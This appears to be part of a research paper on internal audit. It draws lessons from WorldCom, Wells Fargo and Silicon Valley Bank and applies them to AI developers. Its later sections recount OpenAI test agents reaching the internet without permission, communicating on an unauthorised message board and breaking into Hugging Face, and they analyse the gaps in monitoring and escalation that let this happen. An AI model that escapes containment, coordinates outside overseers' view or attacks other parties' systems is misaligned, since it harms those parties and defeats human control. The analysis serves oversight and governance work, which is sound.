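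A slide prepared for the board meeting on 23 May could have alerted the directors a month earlier. On it, an operations manager had split the year's $4.9 billion capital budget into $2.4 billion for operations and $2.5 billion for "Corporate". The split might have led a director to ask what the "Corporate" half was for, but Sullivan persuaded the chief operating officer to remove it. The total stayed the same, so the slide still agreed with everything else the directors had seen.

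WorldCom shows that internal auditors can expose management even while under its control. But Cooper had advantages that spring that she would not have had a year earlier. Ebbers was gone, KPMG had no past opinions to defend, and the committee's chair supported her. The account may also be too favorable to her, because the investigators could interview internal auditors but not Sullivan, Myers or Ebbers. The account of the most important steps is less open to doubt, because the investigators also had emails and accounting records.

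### Wells Fargo: a chief auditor with a line to the board

At Wells Fargo, unlike at WorldCom, the chief auditor reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. He was David Julian, and he also regularly presented to directors. Paul McLinko, who reported to Julian, ran the audits of the bank's retail division, the Community Bank, which had more than 6,000 branches. Wells Fargo followed the three lines model. Under its audit charter, the auditors had to make sure that the bank managed fraud risk effectively and that its pay schemes encouraged the right behaviour.

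Under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals, thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts or moved money without customers' permission, or lied to customers about which products they had to buy together. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought a case against two of the bank's auditors, Julian and McLinko, in January 2020. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) gives a detailed account of what the auditors did about the misconduct between 2013 and 2016.

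McLinko and Julian both knew about the sales misconduct by 2013. In January of that year, McLinko learned that the bank's head of investigations considered it his biggest concern and blamed much of it on sales goals. In November, McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of faking the funding of accounts. He later admitted that he had neither read all of it nor told Julian about it. Julian had received several presentations on sales misconduct, and he read two *Los Angeles Times* articles about it that autumn. He raised the problem at a meeting of executives who oversaw the bank's risks. From January 2014, their quarterly reports nearly always listed sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks.

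The auditors nevertheless planned hardly any tests of sales practices in the branches. In 2014, they audited sales by telephone and online. Between 2014 and 2016, they planned only one audit that would have covered sales practices in branches, a 2015 audit of how the bank opened accounts. In June 2015, the OCC told the bank in writing that internal audit had limited oversight of sales practices. The bank promised to develop a comprehensive approach and named McLinko as one of the people responsible. In October, he approved removing sales practices from the account-opening audit.

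The directors received a different picture:

| Date | What the auditors knew or had done | What directors heard from internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Executives had rated sales conduct a high risk | Risk management at the Community Bank was satisfactory |
| May 2015 | No audit since 2013 had covered sales practices in branches | Several audits over 18 months had found nothing systemic |
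| October 2015 | They believed that the management of sales risks needed improvement | Nothing about this opinion |
| November 2015 and February 2016 | McLinko had removed sales practices from the audit of account opening | The audit would focus on account opening and sales practices |
| May 2017 | The bank had already abolished its retail sales goals | The management of sales risks was weak |

Julian testified that he learned of the narrower audit only in March 2016. If so, he may have made the statements in the fourth row in good faith, because McLinko had supplied their wording before the scope changed and nobody corrected it. After March, the reports to the committee described the audit as a review of account opening but left out that it no longer covered sales practices. McLinko was part of the third line, so important details can be lost within an audit team just as they can in management.

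The directors had asked about the problem. In a May 2015 email, a lawyer at the bank described Julian as under "significant pressure" from the audit committee and regulators not to leave sales practices to the first two lines. The committee then heard that an audit would cover sales practices. It could have learned that this was no longer true by asking for the audit's final scope, but directors who had heard the same assurance three times had little reason to suspect a change.

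Julian could also have influenced executives' pay as a non-voting member of a committee that recommended adjusting bonuses to reflect poor risk management. By 2016, he knew of five formal warnings from the OCC, a critical report by a consultant and his own team's low opinion of how the bank managed sales risks. The OCC found no evidence that he had raised any of this with the committee. That year's memo recommended reducing the incentive pay of the Community Bank's chief risk officer by 4%, or $9,100.

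Julian argued that he had passed on what he knew, and that directors were already hearing about the misconduct from other people. He said that repeating it endlessly would have hidden more useful information. This argument has some force, since directors could also read about the misconduct in the *Los Angeles Times*. The OCC replied that a problem that had lasted almost four years needed repeating. A better reply might be that internal audit could have told directors that nobody was testing the bank's controls in the branches, which they could not have learned from the newspaper.

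He also argued that his team had monitored the business while its controls were changing, which is normal practice. But McLinko himself testified that this monitoring did not test whether the controls worked. A large bank is always changing some of its controls, so auditors could use this argument to avoid ever testing them. An AI developer that updates its safeguards with every model could use the same excuse.

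Both auditors said the OCC should judge them by the IIA's standards, which their experts believed they had met. The OCC called those standards a baseline and applied stricter rules for banks. AI developers have no equivalent rules for internal audit, so their auditors might have a stronger defence if they left out an obvious risk. But the IIA's standards probably would not have excused the auditors in this case, because those standards also require an audit plan based on risk.

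The OCC also found that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the Community Bank. He sat on several of its committees, including those for risk management and internal fraud. An auditor can learn a lot on such committees, and McLinko did receive information about sales misconduct. But that information did not lead to a completed audit of sales practices in the branches after 2013.

In January 2025, the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both men appealed, and McLinko's lawyer told Banking Dive that independent judges would vindicate his client. In April, before any court ruled on the appeal, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, and issued cease-and-desist orders against both. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that the agency was under new leadership and that neither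 man admitted wrongdoing. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, the two settlements totaled less than 2% of the original penalties.

The settlements don't show that the findings were wrong, and much of the evidence consists of audit plans, emails and reports to directors. But no independent court tested the OCC's conclusion that the auditors had been reckless. The OCC had also supervised Wells Fargo throughout the scandal, so it had some interest in blaming the bank's own auditors.

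The bank's directors have given a different explanation. Four of them led the investigation for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), in which a law firm conducted 100 interviews. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, they found that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, had resisted scrutiny, tried to stop others from escalating investigations and kept information from the board. Her lawyers rejected the findings, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). The board reclaimed pay from Tolstedt and the former chief executive, John Stumpf. Wells Fargo (2017) reported that its actions on executives' pay totaled more than $180 million.

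Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the directors had largely ignored their own part in the scandal. They had an obvious interest in finding that executives had deceived them. Tolstedt may well have kept information from the board, but Julian reported directly to the audit committee and could have supplied some of it. The directors' explanation is therefore incomplete unless it covers what they asked internal audit and what internal audit told them.

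### Silicon Valley Bank: warnings addressed to the directors

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's senior leaders for failing to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risks. Interest-rate risk is the risk that a change in rates will hurt a bank, for example by reducing the value of its bonds. Liquidity risk is the risk that a bank will not have enough cash when depositors want their money back. The Federal Reserve also found that the directors had failed to oversee the senior leaders and hold them accountable.

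Supervisors wrote directly to Silicon Valley Bank's directors, so the directors did not depend only on executives to learn that something was wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's financial regulator sent them a letter on 31 May 2022 about a joint review of the bank's risk management and the board's effectiveness (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2023). When the bank failed about nine months later, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

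The supervisors also made it easier to underestimate these warnings. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* quotes a passage saying that supervisors failed to see how serious the bank's problems with governance, liquidity and interest-rate risk were, and kept giving it good ratings. A director who saw a good rating next to a list of warnings might reasonably have thought the warnings were minor. The Federal Reserve (2023) also concluded that when supervisors did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

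The Federal Reserve's four main findings on Silicon Valley Bank concern its leaders, its supervisors and the rules for supervision, not internal audit. They don't establish whether the auditors missed the interest-rate risk, played it down or reported it clearly. The case is more useful as evidence about what happens after a board receives a warning. The bank left 31 warnings from its regulators unresolved, and it probably would not have acted much faster on the same warnings from its own employees.

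This limits what a better reporting line can achieve. An internal auditor at an AI developer could send an accurate finding straight to the audit committee before a release, and the committee could still add it to a list of later fixes. To prevent this, the committee could decide in advance which kinds of finding will delay a release. It would then have to record a reason for any exception, which takes more effort than leaving an item on a list.

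### What the reporting line explains

At WorldCom, the reporting line probably explains much of the delay. Several accountants knew the entries were wrong more than a year before Cooper did. If she had not reported to Sullivan, some of them might have told her, and her team might have audited the accounts earlier. Beresford and colleagues point out that two of the team's first audits of financial matters, covering the wireless business and capital spending, found serious problems. But reporting to Sullivan did not stop the auditors from telling the board once they had found the entries.

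At Wells Fargo, internal audit reported regularly to directors, and its reports made the sales practices problem look smaller. A bank examiner testified that Julian's May 2015 presentation gave the board a false "sense of comfort" by implying that his auditors understood the issue, were working on it and had found nothing wrong. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made the same complaint about the three lines model in general. If directors had heard nothing from internal audit about sales practices, they might have hired someone else to investigate.

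Wells Fargo also shows that auditors can keep bad news from the board by choosing not to test where they know a flaw probably is. The formula for audit quality can hide this, because an auditor who does it could still have a perfect record of reporting what she finds. A test with planted errors wouldn't expose it either, unless someone planted errors in the areas the auditors had chosen not to examine.

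The clearest difference between the two teams was persistence. Cooper continued after Sullivan had screamed at her and asked for a delay. McLinko narrowed an audit that his regulator had good reason to expect. Character may explain part of this difference, and a board can consider it when appointing a chief audit executive but can't write it into a charter. Bobbitt's support may explain another part. But directors at Wells Fargo also wanted the subject covered, so encouragement from the board was not enough.

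A broad mandate did not help either. Wells Fargo's charter covered fraud, pay schemes and employees' compliance with the law, while WorldCom's auditors had traditionally not audited the accounts. In both cases, the audit plan mattered more than the charter. Directors at Wells Fargo could have compared the bank's five highest risks with the list of planned audits. In 2014, they would have found that no audit covered sales in the branches. A developer's audit committee could make the same comparison using the risks in its safety framework.

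The committee would have to check the scope of each audit as well as its title. Wells Fargo's auditors listed their audits of telephone and online sales as coverage of sales risks, which was true, but those audits left out the branches. An audit of "capability testing" at an AI developer might cover the models that the company sells and leave out those that only its staff use. The committee could require auditors to tell it before they remove anything from an approved audit. This would take almost no effort, and with such a rule Wells Fargo's directors would have learned in October 2015 that the only relevant audit had lost its most important part.

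Auditors needed little technical skill in either case. Morse recognised the false entries because they were huge round numbers, and an auditor at Wells Fargo could have checked whether customers had signed for their accounts. Julian agreed in a sworn statement that a competent auditor who knew what he knew would have looked at controls of this kind. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how auditors would cope with evidence that is hard to interpret.

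The directors' response affected the outcome in all three cases. WorldCom's board had been passive for years, and its audit committee worked only three to five hours a year. Yet in June 2002, the committee met within days of Myers' admission and rejected Sullivan's explanation, even though some members had found it plausible. Wells Fargo's directors asked for an audit but did not find out what it covered. Silicon Valley Bank's directors received written warnings but did not hold executives to account. Only WorldCom's board had an auditor who brought it specific entries that the controller could not support.

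### Why these cases are not a fair sample

All three cases are public because something went badly wrong. If a chief auditor finds a serious problem and the board quietly makes management fix it, nobody investigates or publishes a report. The record also leaves out auditors who missed or hid a problem that never came to light. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often internal audit succeeds, or how much a reporting line to the board improves its chances.

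Counting scandals can make a useful arrangement look useless. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a serious hidden problem. At 950 of them, internal audit reports to the board, and 10% of the problems become public scandals. At the other 50, it reports to management, and 40% become scandals. This gives 95 scandals in the first group and 20 in the second. Someone who studied only the scandals would find that 83% happened at companies where internal audit reported to the board, even though those companies were a quarter as likely to have one. The percentages are invented, but internal audit at large banks usually reports to the board, so most scandals at large banks will happen despite that arrangement.

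The WorldCom case may also lead readers to overestimate how often auditors stand up to the executives they report to. If Cooper had agreed to the delay Sullivan wanted, and he had then written off the entries in the restructuring, there might never have been an investigation. Other audit teams may have agreed to similar requests from finance chiefs without anyone finding out.

Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators know which risk caused the disaster and so look for, and find, warnings about that risk, while the auditors had to choose among many. This is a weaker excuse for Wells Fargo's auditors than it might be for others, because the bank's executives had ranked sales conduct among its highest risks. Even so, a fair judgment would depend on how many other high risks they had audited properly, and whether the warnings about those had looked any less serious.

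Bank supervisors could provide a fairer sample, because they examine internal audit at healthy banks as well as failing ones, but they normally keep the results confidential. The May 2022 letter to Silicon Valley Bank's directors was marked restricted, and the Federal Reserve released it only in April 2023, after the bank had failed. The Federal Reserve could publish anonymous figures from all the banks it supervises, such as how often internal auditors reported a serious weakness before examiners found it and how long the board took to act. AI developers could start collecting the same figures now, including for cases where a finding delayed a release and nothing went wrong.

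## Whether auditors can judge frontier AI work

Internal auditors at an AI developer may have to decide whether a test really measures a model's ability to hack, a kind of judgment that the internal auditors at WorldCom and Wells Fargo never had to make. Those auditors also had four advantages that auditors at an AI developer may lack: rules their companies had not written, a profession that trained people to apply them, a business that changed slowly enough to audit, and regulators who could act on a finding. How well the experience from finance applies to AI depends on how much each of these advantages matters.

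### Rules a company writes for itself

An auditor must compare her findings with a criterion. KPMG could reject Scott Sullivan's argument about WorldCom's line costs because he had no power to change accounting standards. If WorldCom had written its own standards, Sullivan could have added a sentence allowing the entries, and Cynthia Cooper's team could have reported only that the policy was unusual.

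Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them at any time. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the framework had belonged to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved in July. Schuett had cited this team as a rare example of risk management at an AI research company. An auditor who began reviewing the framework in June would have had trouble finding the people responsible for it by August, when the text was also about to change.

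New capabilities can be a good reason to rewrite a framework, but a company could also use a rewrite to remove a rule it has just broken. Auditors could guard against this by keeping every dated version and telling the board which changes would have made a past breach compliant. They could also borrow criteria from the EU code or other developers' frameworks, but management can dispute those criteria, and nobody in AI has the authority of an accounting standard-setter to settle the argument.

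Accounting also relies on uncertain estimates, so its contrast with frontier AI is a matter of degree. A company has to estimate how many customers won't pay their bills, for example, and Cooper's team had a dispute of that kind over WorldCom's wireless business. But accountants have agreed methods for making and checking such estimates. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still nascent, so an auditor may have no accepted answer to a question as basic as how many attempts a hacking test needs.

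### People who know both subjects

A company can hire a financial auditor from among many people who trained at accounting firms and have never worked for it. Someone who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities probably learned to at the developer itself, at a rival or at one of the few outside evaluators. A recruit from a rival may know secrets she isn't allowed to use. A former employee can wait out a cooling-off period before she audits her old colleagues, but her knowledge becomes outdated in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubles roughly every six months.

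The shortage of expertise matters less for system-level audits, which ordinary IT and security auditors can mostly handle, than for audits of the models themselves. For model audits, expertise can matter more than access. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR reviewed the test method from documents alone and made recommendations. A generalist with access to every log might not have known what to recommend. However, METR could judge only whether the method was sound, so an auditor would still have to check that OpenAI's staff had followed it.

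### Audits that take longer than the events

Audits usually run annually, and a finding about a bank's branches may still be accurate when the next one begins. At an AI developer, even findings about governance, the most stable kind, can go out of date sooner. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and an audit of who approves what is of little use once the teams have changed.

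Accounting fraud also tends to leave auditors some time. WorldCom's staff made the false line-cost entries over five quarters, and the company could still correct the accounts afterwards. OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone of Bloomberg. Auditors cannot interrupt something that fast, so they can only find out beforehand whether anyone would notice and stop it.

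### A regulator behind the auditor

A bank's internal auditor knows that government examiners may find the same weakness she has. If managers ignore her, she can point to the examiners' likely reaction. The examiners can also criticise her if she leaves out an obvious risk, as the OCC did at Wells Fargo.

Auditors at AI developers have less support of this kind, especially in the United States. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Such investigations may make executives more careful, but they begin after something has gone wrong, whereas bank examiners visit banks that seem healthy. The EU's AI Office is more like a bank supervisor because it can act before harm occurs, but it is unclear whether its staff will look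 at internal audit.

### How banks check their models

Banks have long had a problem similar to AI developers'. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or how much money to hold against losses, and few directors can judge such a model themselves. From 2011, American banks relied on supervisory guidance called SR 11-7 to manage the risks of these models. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

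The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on those estimates. Even a good model can carry high risk if someone uses it for the wrong purpose. The regulators also tell banks to look at the combined risk of all their models, because several may share the same faulty data or assumption.

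When a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, the developers test it first, and then validators examine it, normally before the bank first uses it. Validation has three parts. The validators assess whether the design and assumptions make sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's estimates with what actually happened. They also use ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still works when customers or markets change. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely.

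Validation is supposed to provide "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve's term for critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the company to get it changed. The staff who queried Jérôme Kerviel's trades at Société Générale seem to have lacked mainly standing.

In the three lines model, validators usually belong in the second line. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow its policies. They generally should not repeat the validators' work. In the loan example, an auditor would check, without rebuilding the model, whether the validators got the data they asked for, whether anyone overruled their objections, and whether the bank used the model before they had finished.

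The precedent is weaker than it seems because the regulators explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling such models "novel and rapidly evolving". This could mean that the method doesn't fit these models, or it may just be caution, since KPMG notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Banks must still find suitable controls for these systems, but the guidance doesn't specify them.

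Regulators have also relaxed their approach. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the old guidance applied to all banks, while the new guidance applies to those with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve writes that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the risk function is organised. An AI developer can therefore copy a bank's validation department and reporting line more easily than the rigour of its reviews.

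### What a developer could copy

Most of the bank practices have a plausible equivalent at an AI developer:

| Bank practice | Possible equivalent at an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of models in development or use | List every capable model, including those only staff use, with its tools and safeguards | New versions appear all the time during training |
| Validate a model before first use | Have a separate team check the tests and the containment before a model first runs with tools | Developers often have to run a model to learn what it can do |
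| Give validators expertise, independence and standing | Let validators stop a run, and keep research managers out of decisions on their pay | Few people qualify, and researchers have more prestige |
| Compare estimates with outcomes | Compare test results with what monitoring finds after release | The worst outcomes are too rare to count |
| Have internal audit check the validators | Do the same | The company needs validators first |

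Rare outcomes pose the most serious difficulty. If a bank's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 300 do, validators can be almost certain that the model is wrong. Chance alone would usually keep the number within about 30 of the prediction, at least if defaults are independent. By contrast, an AI developer might estimate that each release has at most a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If that is right, the developer has at least a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without one. If the true figure is 10%, the chance is still 35%. Ten uneventful releases are therefore only weak evidence for the estimate, and validators would have to judge it mainly by whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

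Validators could still use outcomes analysis for common events. A developer that predicts its filter will block 95% of dangerous requests can check this within weeks. Validators could also look for tests with strange results. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898 in the hacking test involved, that none of its models had ever answered correctly. It considers these tasks a substantial contributor to what the agents did. A validator who noticed that models had never solved 22% of a test might have asked whether solutions existed and what a model would do if it couldn't find one. Counting the unsolved tasks is simple, but seeing why they could be dangerous takes some knowledge of how models behave.

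The rule about first use needs adapting because a developer has to test a model before it can understand it. Developers would then have to apply the bank regulators' advice for urgent cases to every new model, with staff watching it more closely the less the company knows about it. In OpenAI's tests, monitoring covered less when the company knew less about the model.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of escalation

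In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. Most of the dates below come from Sabin and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports the contact on 17 July, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how the company made the connection three days later.

| Date | What happened inside OpenAI |
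|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this around that time, and saw an agent using an unauthorised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the board and decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating |
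| By 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests |
| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 17 July | After Hugging Face disclosed an attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that its own agents were responsible |

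OpenAI's staff had seen a sign of the problem 46 days before the breach and had traced an alert to the message board two weeks before it. This information did not reach the people who led the response on 5 July. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

A rapid review would probably have come too late. If auditors had started one on 26 May and taken the usual six to eight weeks, they would have finished between 7 July, four days before the breach, and 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly admitted its role. Auditors can warn the board before they finish, as Cooper did at WorldCom. But someone would first have had to tell them what the internal team had seen, and the company's problem was that this information wasn't passed on.

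A regular planned audit earlier in the year would have been more likely to succeed. It could most usefully have examined which safeguards covered which activities. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring covered many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. An auditor could have listed every activity in which a capable model could use tools and asked which monitors applied. She would have found that a model with reduced safeguards, on a test designed to bring out dangerous skills, was monitored less than a model helping an engineer write software.

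OpenAI reduced the safeguards because filters and refusals would have hidden how capable the models were. This doesn't explain the missing monitor, since software that only alerts staff need not lower a test score. An auditor could have asked who had approved going without one, and reported it if nobody had.

Management would presumably have replied that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested and validated that environment, and an auditor without specialist skills might have accepted this. But she could at least have checked how often anyone reviewed it. IT之家's *OpenAI 高管会议室发现“窃听”设备后，知情人士称员工多年不断反映安全漏洞*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, cites three people who said that OpenAI's internal tools, including its test environments, lacked regular security reviews and that staff did not always test changes to them. OpenAI replied that it reviews them regularly. Outsiders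 can't tell who is right, but an internal auditor could probably find out in a few days by asking for the review records.

Auditors could also have examined escalation, for example by running a drill in which they gave one team an invented report of an agent with unauthorised internet access and checked whether the report reached someone able to stop the test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests the old rules were unclear, which an auditor could have reported even without a drill.

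A review of past alerts would have been less reliable, because a sample can reveal frequent mishandling but will probably miss an isolated case. Suppose a company has 200 alerts in a quarter and staff mishandle 20 of them. An auditor who reads 30 at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one mishandled alert. If staff mishandle only one, she has a 15% chance of reading it, even if it is the most important alert of the quarter.

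Only live monitoring could have caught the agents while they were acting. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because during its investigation the company used hindsight to improve how its monitors detect this type of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff had an alert but let the evaluation continue.

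OpenAI has since tightened its response to the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives auditors an unusually clear criterion, because they can compare when responders were paged with when somebody paused the run or recorded a reason not to. The rule also leaves less room for the kind of judgement that went wrong in June, though staff under pressure may become too quick to call an alert false.

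Choosing the right audit is easier now than it was in spring 2026. A full list of safeguards might have contained 20 gaps, and the auditors would not have known which one would lead to a breach. Still, any sensible ranking of those gaps should have put one in the monitoring of hacking tests near the top.

### What the directors heard

In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, two employees said they had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal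 channels for reporting them.

If this account is accurate, an internal audit function could have helped most by taking the warning to the board. The auditors could have compared the employees' emails with the list of monitored activities and given the directors a finding that didn't depend on whom they believed. An ordinary audit of escalation might have missed the problem, because the warning reached senior people and they decided not to act on it.

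The date the board's Safety and Security Committee first learned of the unauthorised activity does not seem to be public. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research infrastructure and their effects. Fortune (2026) quotes a 24 July statement that the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight. A few days later, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with its Safety Advisory Group and the committee. These statements do not show whether the directors knew about the late May observation or the 27 June alert before the breach, or what they learned about either afterwards.

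The briefings also came from the company whose conduct was under review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was separately continuing to review its own processes for responding to such incidents. An internal audit team could do the review of processes and report directly to the committee, so that the managers who took part in the response would not be judging themselves.

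Telling the board would not necessarily have been enough. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carries the Reuters report, cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Those concerns were mainly about outsiders obtaining the company's secrets, so they don't show that directors knew about unmonitored tests. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. The report still makes it harder to assume that directors would have acted on another warning, though a documented finding with a deadline is harder to ignore than a complaint.

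### Whether checking the process is enough

One view is that auditors need only check the process. They would leave the science to the validators, as internal auditors at banks do, and ask who approved a test, what monitored it and who could stop it. The Hugging Face incident largely supports this view. An auditor would not have needed to understand how the agents worked to find that monitoring had a gap, that the authority to stop a run was unclear and that knowledge had stayed with one team.

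The opposing view is that such checks miss what matters most. On 27 June, a tool raised an alert, and staff investigated it, found the source and made a decision. An auditor with a checklist might have recorded this as a control that worked. To object, she would have had to know that agents communicating without permission could be far more dangerous than agents working alone, which the staff on call apparently didn't recognise. She might also have recorded the isolated test environment as a working control, because it had passed its tests despite having flaws nobody knew about.

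Process checks seem worthwhile on this evidence, because they could have alerted the board to the monitoring gap months earlier. They can't replace technical judgement, but the bank precedent suggests that most of it should come from validators. The auditors would need to know enough to tell whether the validators are competent. They could ask for cases in which a validator's objection changed a test or delayed a run, and bring in an outside specialist to repeat one or two reviews.

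This division of labour does not work at a developer that has no independent validators, or has just dissolved the team that came closest. Two or three internal auditors could not fill the gap by learning to evaluate models themselves, and if they tried, they would be auditing their own work within a year. But even with no knowledge of AI, they could find out that nobody independent of the research teams was checking the tests, and report that to the board.
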